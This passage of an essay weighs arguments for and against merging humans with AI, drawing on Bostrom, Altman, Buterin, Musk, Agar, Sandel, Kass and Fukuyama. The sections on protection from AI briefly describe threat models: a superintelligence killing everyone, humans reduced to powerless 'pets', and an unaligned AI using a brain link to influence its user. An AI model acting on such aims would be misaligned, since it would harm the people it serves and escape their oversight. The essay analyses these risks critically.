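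Being able to choose helps. A person who could inspect three lives and take the best could expect 0.75, whether the collection held 9 lives or 99. If she already had a life worth 0.7 and jumped irreversibly into a random one, she would lose 0.2 on average. If she could try the new life, measure its value correctly and return to her old one whenever it was better, she could expect 0.745, a small gain. This fits Bostrom's advice in *Transhumanist Values* that people explore the posthuman realm carefully and in small steps.

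However, the trial might make the old life worse to return to. Bostrom opens his later paper with the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley's remark that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to the brightest throne on earth with more loathing than we would feel on entering a dungeon. If Berkeley was right, the person who went back would no longer find her old life worth 0.7. She would also have to judge the new life accurately, and it is a further question whether people could judge such lives before entering them.

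The calculation depends on its assumptions:

- **A single scale.** It treats all lives as comparable. Bostrom assumes only that some pairs of lives are.
- **The same odds for every life.** If posthuman lives can reach values above 1, the example understates what they offer. If human lives suit us unusually well, it overstates it. If nearly all possible minds would be miserable, the best life might still be superb, but a random choice would be terrible.
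- **Independent values.** Similar lives probably have similar values. Ninety variations on one kind of life would add much less than ninety lives that differed in every respect.

Nobody knows how the values of posthuman lives are spread, so the figure of 91% is not an estimate of anything real.

### Values that may already be ours

Posthuman music could be wonderful and still seem irrelevant to someone who has no wish to hear it. Bostrom answers this objection with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that a value is something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions (*Dispositional theories of value*, 1999). In Bostrom's version, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it after reasoning perfectly, learning all the relevant facts and becoming fully acquainted with it.

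As Bostrom explains the theory, valuing something means wanting to want it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes wants them but doesn't value them. A woman who finds opera boring may wish she could enjoy it, in which case she values something she doesn't yet want. Someone could value posthuman music without ever having thought about it, if she would want to want it were she able to hear it properly. Bostrom concludes that people wouldn't have to give up their values to explore posthuman ones. Our biology may prevent us from realizing some of our own ideals.

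The theory has trouble when becoming acquainted with something means changing the brain we use to value it. One implant might let a listener hear new structure in music, and she loves what she hears. Another might make her love advertising jingles that sound exactly as they did before. She sincerely endorses both results, but she seems to have discovered something only with the first. To exclude the jingles, a defender of the theory must count only changes that improve her reasoning, knowledge or acquaintance, and not those that only give her new tastes. The two kinds of change might be hard to tell apart in a mind very different from ours.

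Lewis lists five questions that his definition raises, including who counts as the "we" whose dispositions determine what is valuable. He says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's own name for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

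In the symposium where Lewis first presented his theory, Michael Smith (1989) defended a rival theory that depends less on individual psychology. Smith holds that an act is right if a person would desire to do it after reasoning from certain valid principles, and that all rational creatures who reasoned this way would share the desire. If the value of a life worked similarly, a posthuman who reasoned better than we do would be a good guide to what we should want. On Lewis's theory, she would be a good guide only if she still shared the dispositions that determine our values. Smith accepts that the principles his theory needs may not exist.

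Bostrom doesn't claim that either Lewis's theory or the testimony of gifted people proves his conclusion. Today's best judges are not perfectly rational or fully informed, and they haven't experienced the enhancements. He calls his argument defeasible, meaning it gives some reason to accept the conclusion but further information could overturn it. Critics might, for instance, find a mistake in the reasoning of very old people who judge that another healthy year would be good for them.

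He also assumes that posthumans would live in a society that suits them as well as ours suits us and offers them comparable opportunities. He doesn't predict that such a society will arise. We can therefore learn little from his argument about a lone posthuman with no equals to talk to, or about a customer who could hear the new music only while she kept up her payments.

### Why enhancement is called the point

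Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007) shows the attitude behind calling enhancement the point, rather than a means to something else. Its narrator, an inhabitant of a posthuman utopia, challenges present-day readers to transform themselves, which he describes as growing up. He tells them that technology is necessary but only part of the task. He says they will need new capacities to take part in his way of life, and more than 80 years, which he considers too short for a soul to mature.

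Advocates who call enhancement the point may be making any of three claims, and each gives a different reason to merge with AI.

**Enhancement serves other goals.** A medical researcher with a better memory might find a treatment sooner. Bostrom says we can value capacities as we value health or money, because they normally make a life go better, without supposing that they are good in themselves. If this were the only reason for enhancement, a separate AI that found the treatment first would do just as well. The researcher would not need to change her own mind, and it would be a mistake to call enhancement the point.

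**Developing one's capacities is good in itself.** On this view, a student who comes to understand a proof gains something valuable even if a computer found the proof years ago. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle. Mill was sympathetic to it and believed that a "desire of perfection" is part of human nature, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*. A separate AI cannot give the student this good, because her own understanding has to grow. A merger would not provide it either if the AI did the understanding and passed her the answer.

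Bostrom allows for this claim but doesn't rely on it. When he says that gains in capacity have "intrinsic" benefits, he means benefits that don't come from outside rewards or from outdoing other people. Someone could value a musical ear only for the joy it brings, and that benefit would still be intrinsic in his sense.

He also argues that posthuman capacities could be extremely valuable even if people got them without effort, though he allows that effort might add to their value. For example, someone who became fluent in Japanese overnight through an implant could read Japanese novels and talk to Japanese-speaking neighbours, but she would miss any value that comes from years of learning.

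The central claim of *Transhumanist Values* is that enhancement is how people find new values. Bostrom says the core transhumanist value is having the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm, and he describes enhancement as a means to that end. He thinks education, philosophical reflection and a fairer society can help only to a limited extent.

Enhancement is a means here too, but an unusual one, because nobody can specify the end in advance. We know what a cure for cancer would do before anyone finds one, but we don't know what a posthuman art form would offer. On Bostrom's view, we may not be able to know until we can appreciate it. A separate AI could report that it had discovered marvellous music, but the report wouldn't let us enjoy music we couldn't follow.

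Bostrom gives a modest example of what exploration might find. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, he writes, they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth, or they might have reached levels of maturity that we can barely imagine. He thinks the second possibility is serious enough to be a reason to find out. It is a good reason to explore, but a much weaker reason to make an irreversible change.

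Some enthusiasts would add that enhancement is the point because humans exist to strive. In his 2008 paper, Bostrom considers whether humans have a *telos*, a natural purpose that determines what is good for them. He is answering critics who think a human would gain no more from becoming posthuman than a clover would from becoming a rhododendron. If our good consists in flourishing as the kind of thing we are, a different kind of flourishing might not be good for us.

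Bostrom first considers the evolutionary purpose of passing on as many copies of our genes as possible, including through relatives. Many attractive kinds of enhancement would fail by this standard, especially any that replaced our genes. But he finds it hopeless as an account of a good life. He remarks that a man who wanted to maximise his genetic success today might do best by donating as much sperm as he could to fertility clinics.

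Aristotle's answer, that humans are rational animals whose purpose is to develop and use their reason, has had many more defenders. Bostrom points out that this view would favour enhancement, because a posthuman could exercise reason at least as well as we can. Critics who want to use Aristotle's answer against enhancement would have to show that human good depends on our particular limits as well as on our reason.

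Bostrom also refuses to accept a purpose that suits his own side. People sometimes claim that it is human nature to overcome every limit. Bostrom says he doesn't know whether this is true, since people resisted many great inventions and persecuted the inventors. Even if it were true, he says, we couldn't conclude from it whether we should become posthuman, because human nature also contains much that is "thoroughly unrespectable".

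## The case that merging would protect us from AI

Some people would merge with AI for safety, even if posthuman music didn't appeal to them. They expect AI to surpass unaided humans and leave them powerless against it, and they see merging as the way to avoid that.

### Three dangers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He writes that superhuman AI is coming unless humanity destroys itself first. He expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, so he calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". It would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, he writes, humans may be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

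Altman uses "merge" loosely, to include both plugging electrodes into our brains and becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. These examples fit his conclusion poorly, since they involve software directing people, and he wants to merge so that people still matter.

Elon Musk's version of the argument reached a wide audience through the blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* in 2017. Musk told Urban that people who stayed separate from AI might end up like house cats, and that this would be one of the better outcomes. He also feared that a small group would control the strongest AI. He proposed giving everyone an AI that works as an extension of their own will, which would keep power spread out.

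Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distinguished three dangers in a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The first is that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. If people prevent that, a government might use AI to build a dictatorship that nobody can escape. If they prevent that too, they could still become pets with no say in the future, because competition would favour whoever handed the most decisions to machines. Buterin thinks it is obvious that superintelligence will run the world, and he would prefer that superintelligence to be human.

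Vitalik Buterin doubts that anyone can simply ban superintelligent AI. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he writes that somebody will eventually build one unless a world government can find and stop every small group working on it, and he fears such a government too. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also warns that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance, and it lists the "accelerated fusion of man and machine" among the breakthroughs people will need to keep control of the world.

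A defence against one of these dangers may be useless against another. An implant that made an employee as productive as an AI would keep her from becoming an AI's pet, but it would not stop an AI that tried to kill her.

People also disagree about how bad it would be to become a pet. Wiblin says he enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't understand ran his life and kept him safe, and he can imagine enjoying something similar again. Buterin answers that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and he points to people with tens of millions of dollars who keep working. Wiblin suspects these people are just more visible than those happy with a quiet family life. If tastes differ this much, avoiding irrelevance gives some people a reason to merge but doesn't make merging necessary for everyone.

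### Merge Labs

In January 2026, Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs to pursue the idea. The company describes its long-term mission as bridging "biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that it has raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others, and that it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

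Merge Labs wants to reach far more neurons than today's implants do, without putting anything solid into brain tissue. Its founders are exploring ultrasound first, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain, whereas electrodes go in only a few millimetres and detect only the neurons near them. Co-founder Sumner Norman says ultrasound can pick out details about a hundred microns across. At the density of the mapped piece of cortex described earlier, a cube that wide holds about 16 neurons. The company therefore hopes to add proteins to neurons to convert each cell's activity into a signal ultrasound can detect.

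Most of this technology isn't yet ready for medical use. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a fully external one might follow. Like its rivals, the company will begin with medical trials.

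Altman's 2017 argument is hard to find in what the company and its backers now say. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises a natural way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI" and doesn't mention protection from AI. Co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory that he wants people to use AI to become more creative and understand more. He said a device for this would widen "our own experience of the world and the universe". His reasoning is closer to Bostrom's case for greater minds than to Altman's fear of a conflict between species.

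### Leaving the biological brain behind

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers, who helped develop the extended mind thesis, describes four possibilities for humans in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. Humans could die out. They could live in isolation from the machines, which Chalmers compares to a society that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere. They could live alongside the machines as inferiors, which might not work because the machines would run so much faster, and would threaten to make human lives less significant. Or they could integrate with the machines by becoming superintelligent themselves.

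Chalmers prefers integration, but he thinks people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines would probably have to give up their biological core altogether in the long run. Enhancing the brain might be enough at first. Giving up the biological core would mean either replacing the brain gradually or uploading it and then enhancing the upload.

Buterin also starts with brain-computer interfaces and sees uploading as an eventual further step, according to CryptoSlate's *Buterin sees benefit of ‘uploading’ minds*. Once a person has been uploaded, it is unclear whether they have merged with AI. In *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, mishka and Helm-Burger discuss whether merged humans and digital humans can be told apart at all, and why digital humans might be safer.

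This means the defensive argument may require more than an implant. Someone who accepts an implant to stay relevant may later, for the same reason, have to replace the brain that the implant was meant to help. If she would not survive the replacement, merging would have protected a successor instead of her.

### What a faster connection would add

The most modest kind of merger is an implant that speeds up communication. Buterin says a brain-computer interface could cut the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, according to FXStreet (2023). This is open to niplav's objection that most proposals for merging offer only faster interaction. Suppose an engineer spends 10 seconds typing each instruction to an AI and 30 seconds thinking about each answer. An implant that made the typing instant would shorten each round from 40 seconds to 30, so she would work a third faster.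 To keep up with a machine a thousand times faster, she would have to think faster too.

Bostrom made a broader case against implants for healthy people in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding and electrodes that move out of place. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep-brain implants did worse than other patients on measures such as verbal fluency and verbal memory. A healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify these risks.

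He doubts that the benefit would be large, because people can already get most of it through their eyes, ears and hands. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to making sense of them. An implant that picked up silent speech would do little that a microphone and speech-recognition software can't. People are limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from information, so a faster connection would achieve little unless most of the brain were upgraded as well. A device that did all that work would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and it wouldn't need to be implanted.

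Merge Labs' method, if it works, would answer Bostrom's point about surgery. It wouldn't by itself answer his point about meaning.

Urban's essay contains a possible answer, because it describes more than speed. Words, he argues, are compressed approximations of thoughts, and a direct link could carry the thoughts themselves. He and the writer Ramez Naam distinguish four levels at which a brain might draw on knowledge stored online:

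- **Level 1:** The person asks for a fact and the answer appears as text in her mind's eye.
- **Level 2:** She asks, and a second later she simply knows the answer.
- **Level 3:** She knows it the moment she wants it, and can't tell whether it came from her own memory.
- **Level 4:** She understands something complex, such as *Moby Dick*, as well as if she had read it and formed opinions about it.

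Level 1 would be like using a search engine without a screen. Level 4 would be a real gain in intelligence, but Naam expects it to take a very long time, if it ever happens. Bostrom says it is difficult because each brain stores ideas in its own way, whereas computers can exchange files because they share standard formats. Sending *Moby Dick* to a reader's neurons would first require working out how her brain represents whales, obsession and everything else in the book.

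Bostrom doubted that implants would become common soon. His doubts don't show that a deep connection is impossible, but the levels that could be built first would protect people least.

### A fixed gain against a growing rival

Even a large gain in ability protects a person only briefly if it stays fixed while AI improves. Suppose a designer and an AI can each finish one design a day, and the AI's output doubles every year. If an implant raises the designer's output to eight a day, the AI catches up in three years. After ten years, it finishes 1,024 a day, while she still finishes eight.

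Multiplying a person's ability by *k* keeps her ahead for log₂*k* doublings. In this example, doubling the implant's effect would keep her ahead for one more year, and an implant that made her a thousand times as productive would do so for just under ten years in total.

An obvious reply is that the AI half of a merged person would improve as well. How far this helps depends on how much of the work still passes through her brain. Suppose a design takes the merged designer 100 minutes, of which her AI does 90 and she spends 10 judging the result. A separate AI also starts at 100 minutes but does everything itself. Each doubling halves only the time that the AIs spend:

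| Doublings of AI speed | Merged designer | Separate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1 | 55 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 15.6 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 10 | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds |

However fast her AI becomes, the designer can never finish in under 10 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. She could finish sooner by judging less, but then she would contribute less to the design, and eventually she would be credited for the AI's work.

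Wiblin argues that a human would slow down a powerful AI, much as a bird would slow down a plane built around it, because the plane is so much more powerful. He expects the pressures that push companies and armies to adopt AI to push them to drop the human as well. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander gives chess as a case where this has already happened. He says that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters paired with chess engines could beat engines playing alone, but that now the human adds nothing. He expects the same to be true in general by the time anyone can merge with AI, so that merging would leave a few rich eccentrics slightly less far behind the machines than everyone else.

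Buterin replies that, unlike flight, intelligence isn't easy to specify. Success in human affairs often depends on politics. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's theory that intelligence evolved largely because people had to deceive each other and see through deception. He adds that engineers already build AI "around a bird", since they train it on text and video that humans made.

Buterin's point about training is weaker than it seems, because it shows only that human culture was useful for making AI. An AI that has learned from the text doesn't need a living author attached to it. His point about politics is better. Ten minutes of the designer's judgement would be worth the wait if she noticed something about her client that the AI couldn't. Whether people still add anything of this kind can partly be measured, and the answer may change as AI improves. Buterin acknowledges that competition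 might eventually remove the human contribution, and perhaps even select against consciousness.

Wiblin concludes that hybrids would last only if governments could ban AI with no human in it, which he thinks would be difficult. This is a particular problem for Buterin, who turned to merging partly because he thought only an all-powerful government could enforce such a ban.

### Joining an AI that has other aims

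Altman argues that separate species would fight, whereas merged ones would be on the same team. But connecting two parties doesn't give them the same goals. A faster phone line to a burglar won't stop him wanting your paintings. Hudson (2017), in a reply to Altman, notes that merging relies on the assumption that machines "will want to bring us with them".

If an AI is already aligned with the people it serves, they don't need to merge with it to be safe from it. If it isn't aligned, a link to their brains gives it another way to influence them. Merging would therefore prevent AI from killing everyone only if merging itself made the AI aligned or helped people align other systems.

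Musk's proposal assumes that the AI would work purely as an extension of its owner's will, so it would have no aims that conflicted with hers. But engineers would have to know how to build an AI that reliably did what its owner wanted. That is much of the alignment problem, and putting the AI inside her head would not solve it.

A faster link might help in the second way. Someone who could see what an AI was about to do and react within milliseconds would have more chances to correct it. This would work only as long as she could recognise the AI's mistakes. An engineer can't reject a bridge design for a flaw that no human engineer would notice, however quickly the design reaches her.

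The argument is stronger against the danger of dictatorship. If every citizen controlled an equally powerful AI, a would-be dictator would face millions of capable opponents. Ordinary, separate assistants could provide much of this protection if everyone had them. The protection would also depend on how AI improves. Buterin observes that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between their owners stay the same, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, whoever starts slightly ahead gains a growing lead. A single sudden breakthrough could be enough to put one owner far ahead of everyone else.

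### Whether it would come in time

To protect us, merging would also have to become possible before AI becomes dangerous. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* reported Musk's 2017 forecast that healthy people could get implants as computer interfaces within eight to 10 years. That period ends in 2027, and Neuralink is still testing its device on people with disabilities. Wiblin told Buterin in 2024 that dangerous AI might arrive within five or 10 years, well before anyone could merge with it.

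Buterin accepts that he could be completely wrong about the path and suggests exploring about ten at once. But he thinks the work would help even if it comes late, because engineers who build interfaces are less likely to cause a disaster than engineers racing to build a "silicon god", and because a rich interface industry would have a commercial reason to argue against AI that is fully separate from humans. Merge Labs is an awkward example for this hope, since its best-known founder runs OpenAI, which builds separate AI systems. OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs and is helping with its research.

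*AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) recommends that AI should be a bicycle for the mind. This is a much looser coupling than merging, and people can have it now.

### Making people smarter without AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that AI far beyond human ability would be deadly but draws a different conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to developing such systems. He has argued that humanity should use the time to make people smarter biologically, for example by changing their genes. Much more intelligent researchers might be able to tell, before anyone tried them, which plans for aligning a superintelligence would fail. Today's researchers may get only one attempt, and Yudkowsky doesn't trust them to know when they are wrong.

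He wants to enhance human minds but rejects merging them with AI. A person can't merge with a superintelligent AI until somebody has built one, and he thinks building it would kill everyone first. Geneticists could raise human intelligence without creating a new agent whose aims people would have to get right. A supporter of this plan could agree with everything Bostrom says about the value of greater minds and still want Merge Labs to fail.

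Biological enhancement is slow, however. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that selecting the most promising of ten embryos by their genes could add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and the child would need some 20 years to grow up. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory might achieve far more, but scientists can't yet do this with human embryos, and those children would have to grow up too. Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait if it worked, but until it does, a halt might have to last for decades.

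Altman wrote in 2017 that scientific progress of this kind "probably cannot be stopped", but he ended the same post by saying that the world needed to coordinate. If governments could coordinate well enough to halt AI, they would remove the main defensive reason to merge with it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's smarter researchers will probably arrive too late, and the implants will too on present schedules.

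## The case that radical enhancement would cost us human goods

Yudkowsky rejects merging but still wants people to become much more intelligent. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that some of what makes a human life good depends on having roughly human abilities, so a large enough gain in ability could remove more good than it added.

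Michael Sandel, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama also expect people to lose something through enhancement, but they wrote about drugs and genes. Sandel's essay *The Case against Perfection* (2004) is mostly about athletes and about parents who design their children. Kass's *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003) and Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) are about biotechnology. Agar also wrote about machines, criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to free people from their biology.

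A chess player is a useful test case for all four. A club player might get an implant that contains a chess engine. At each turn the best move would occur to her, and she would play it.

### How much enhancement is too much

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, and rejects only radical enhancement. Genes that let someone run like today's elite sprinters would be moderate, while a mind that dramatically exceeded Einstein's would be radical. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) notes that an earlier book of his defended a liberal position on improving children's genes. McBain's *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (2014) explains that for Agar the extent of a change matters and the means don't. His argument therefore applies to an AI implant as readily as to a drug, provided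 the enhancement is radical.

Agar borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, which MacIntyre also explained using chess. Prize money is an external good of chess, because playing well is only one way to get money. Planning an attack is an internal good, because it is part of playing. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), Agar thinks enthusiasts such as Kurzweil attend mainly to external goods and so assume that more ability always brings more benefit, even if each gain is worth less than the last. Agar calls this the objective ideal. Under his own anthropocentric ideal, he judges abilities by human standards and counts internal goods too. On this view, an extra 100 IQ points might make someone's life better, while an extra 500 might make it worse.

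Agar attributes the fall to the way people understand one another. Anyone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences, but nobody can do this for a robotic super-Messi, and Agar thinks we value such feats less as a result. This explains why superhuman chess might not interest us, but it doesn't show that a superhuman would feel the same way. Agar answers that value is partly relative to species, so experiences that members of one species rightly prize may be worth little to members of another. He argues that we should decide about enhancement by what is good for beings like us, not by what our successors would enjoy.

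Agar applies this to a chip much like the club player's. The chess computer Deep Blue held 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone with a chip that powerful could play Deep Blue on equal terms. But according to the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar thinks that she would lose the experience of developing her talent over many years, and that if every player had the chip, the game would lose its point.

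Suppose we could score what chess gives each member of the club, with invented numbers:

| | External goods | Internal goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the implant | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| She alone has it | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Everyone has it | 10 | 5 | 15 |

She gains while she is the only one with an implant, because she wins the prizes. Once everyone has one, the prizes are shared out as before, but nobody plans an attack any more, and she has no extra winnings to make up for that loss.

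Whether enhancement makes a person worse off depends on the activity, because the fall in internal goods must exceed the rise in external ones. Outside chess, the external goods can be enormous. Agar accepts that radically enhanced scientists might cure cancer, but replies that we can pursue a cure by improving our tools and leave our minds at a human scale. Chess already works this way. Phones have played better than any human for years, and people still enjoy the game because the rules bar players from using them.

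This makes Agar's case an argument for keeping AI separate, so the problems of separate AI are also problems for his case. Someone who agrees with Buterin that separate AI will leave people powerless can't accept Agar's solution without addressing that danger. The extended mind thesis also challenges the distinction between improving a tool and improving its user. If Otto's notebook is already part of his mind, an engine on a phone might become part of a player's mind. Agar devotes part of a chapter to whether he can draw this distinction in a principled way.

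The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that chess would still leave room for human ingenuity unless the chip contained every conceivable game. But if grandmasters now add nothing to an engine's play, as Alexander says, any ingenuity that remains belongs to the engine and not to the club player. The reviewer objects more convincingly that people who found our hardest problems boring could look for harder ones. Bostrom agrees, and adds that a mind discovers new kinds of project as it grows. Philosophical Disquisitions similarly says that internal goods seem to come from activities and not from abilities themselves. Greater ability might therefore make possible new activities with their own internal goods.

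But the person has to meet the challenge herself. An implanted engine that supplied her moves in chess would also supply them in a harder game. If the implant improved her own ability to see ten moves ahead, she would still have plenty to do, and Agar would have to argue instead that the new game's pleasures weren't good for a being like her. She could also switch the engine off when she wanted to play unaided. The loss is unavoidable only if she can't, for instance because artificial parts have replaced the tissue she used to play with.

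### Gifts, effort and equal rights

Sandel thinks effort is secondary, since nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. He wants to protect the recognition that talents are gifts, which people can develop but can't take full credit for. He argues that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery and erodes our "openness to the unbidden", the theologian William May's phrase for a willingness to accept what we didn't choose.

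A club player who loses can blame her lack of talent, but once implants are on sale, losing becomes a failure to buy the right one. The problem gets worse when everyone has an implant, because anyone who falls behind then seems to have chosen to. Sandel also fears that people who see their success as entirely their own work will feel they owe less to the unlucky.

Sandel's argument only partly applies to merger. Its clearest cases involve parents who impose their wishes on a child, whereas the chess player decides for herself. The implant may even reduce her mastery, since it gives her moves she neither planned nor understands. Those moves are unbidden, but hardly in the sense Sandel meant. Kass, who shares much of Sandel's unease, points out that diseases are also given to us, so people need some further standard for deciding which gifts to keep.

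Kass's own objection is that people who improve through practice or study can understand how what they did made them better, whereas a drug acts directly on the body or mind. The person who takes it feels the effect but plays no part that she could recognise as her own doing, so the improvement isn't her achievement.

This objection applies to the chess implant more than to most of the drugs Kass discusses. A sprinter on steroids still has to run, whereas the implant does the club player's thinking for her. Giving everyone the implant wouldn't help either, because two players would then be passing moves between two engines. The objection is weaker against an implant that only helped her learn, because she would still study endgames and lose many games, and she could see how the study had made her stronger.

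Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share. He calls what remains of a person after we set aside accidental traits such as skin colour, class and talent "Factor X". He identifies it with the way reason, language and other traits combine in a human being, not with any single trait. He fears that if biotechnology altered that combination for some people, the belief that everyone has the same rights would lose its basis.

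Fukuyama defines human nature by traits that come from our genes. An implant doesn't change those genes, so the club player's children would inherit nothing from it. His argument has more force against gradual replacement of the brain, which could change how reason and emotion work together. Unlike the other arguments, his is weaker if everyone changes in the same way, because people would again share a nature, though a new one. The danger he describes is greatest while some people have changed and others haven't, so it matters who can afford to merge and who can refuse.

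Agar has a version of this worry that doesn't depend on genes. Most people think a rescuer who can save only a person or a cat from a fire should save the person. We also experiment on animals to find treatments for people. Agar fears that radical cognitive enhancement would produce "post-persons", beings whose moral status exceeded ours as ours is thought to exceed a cat's. They might then be entitled to sacrifice us for their own important purposes.

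A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that beings with better moral judgement might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer that we have undervalued animals, and so treat us more kindly than we treat cats. That is possible, but our safety would then depend on their judgement. A more basic difficulty for Agar is that ability doesn't affect status among humans. A chess grandmaster, for example, has no stronger claim to be rescued than a beginner. Agar agrees that all persons now have equal status, so he needs to explain why a further increase in ability would create a higher rank when existing differences in ability don't.

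### Clovers, farmers and medals

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare people with clovers, which would gain nothing by becoming rhododendrons. He argues that plants have interests only metaphorically, in the way that a squeaky wheel would "benefit" from oil. A human being has literal interests, which depend partly on what she cares about or would care about under certain conditions, and she can want to understand more than she does.

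Bostrom also doesn't think that a person's present way of life gives her a reason to keep it. A farmer ought to tend her crops for as long as she farms, but it doesn't follow that she ought to remain a farmer. Humans have reason to sleep, but that is no reason to refuse a change that would free them from needing it. As long as the club player enjoys working out an attack, she has a reason to leave her engine off, but Bostrom would deny that this pleasure is a reason to remain someone who enjoys it.

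Some interests don't lapse so easily. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs whose deepest commitment is to his wife, but she dearly wants him not to become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that changing might be bad for Bloggs all things considered, even if he understood more and lived longer. He says the same of people who have firmly resolved for their own sake not to change, but he treats such people as exceptions. Agar's conclusion would hold generally only if nearly everyone had an interest of this kind.

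Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that they do. He thinks all human societies share only a few values, such as security, love of one's children and some sympathy for strangers. Beyond these, people differ widely. Many are frustrated by human limits, and wanting to escape them may be as human as wanting to keep them. He also rejects Agar's suggestion that radical enhancement would probably split humanity into groups that no longer interbreed. He says the barriers would be mostly psychological and might be no greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures and classes.

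Bostrom's reply to the argument from effort is that posthuman capacities would be valuable in the way good health is, rather than in the way an Olympic medal is. A medal won by cheating is worth little, because the athlete wanted to win a fair contest by certain means. But a patient who recovers doesn't usually think less of her recovery because she owes it to a pill.

Chess is plainly like the medal, so Kass is right about the club player. The comparison does more to support merger in other cases. If an implant relieved her insomnia, she would have no reason to wish she had earned her sleep. Understanding is harder to classify. She might not care how she came to follow a difficult proof, as long as she really followed it.

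### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose their own less reliable service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

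Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias in arguments about enhancement. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity should consider whether it would also be bad to lower it. If so, they must explain why the present level can't be improved on. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity can usually take a wide range of values, and few of them are local optima, meaning values better than anything slightly higher or lower. It would be a coincidence if human intelligence were at one.

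The fact that a trait evolved may not be a good reason to keep it. Evolution favours reproduction over happiness, and it worked under limits that have since relaxed. For example, a larger brain needed more food when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous, but we now have supermarkets and caesarean sections.

Kass chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, whose report *Beyond Therapy* came close to applying this test to the length of life. It raised the possibility that if very long lives are worth less, people should live shorter lives than they do now. It then said that the council wouldn't favour this and didn't regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject just when it should have given readers an argument.

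Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass the reversal test, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have today. Agar easily passes on intelligence, because he would welcome a moderate increase and so puts the best level somewhere above the present one. Bostrom and Ord also admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since it isn't surprising if the best level lies somewhere in a wide range.

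To apply the test to merger, we have to choose what to reverse. If we choose intelligence, a critic who rejects every increase needs to justify that position. If we choose how closely people are coupled to AI, many critics pass the test because they would happily reduce it, for instance by taking chatbots out of classrooms. Some differences between keeping an AI on a screen and joining one to your brain aren't matters of quantity, however. The club player might object to the engine because it plays instead of her, and that has no opposite to consider.

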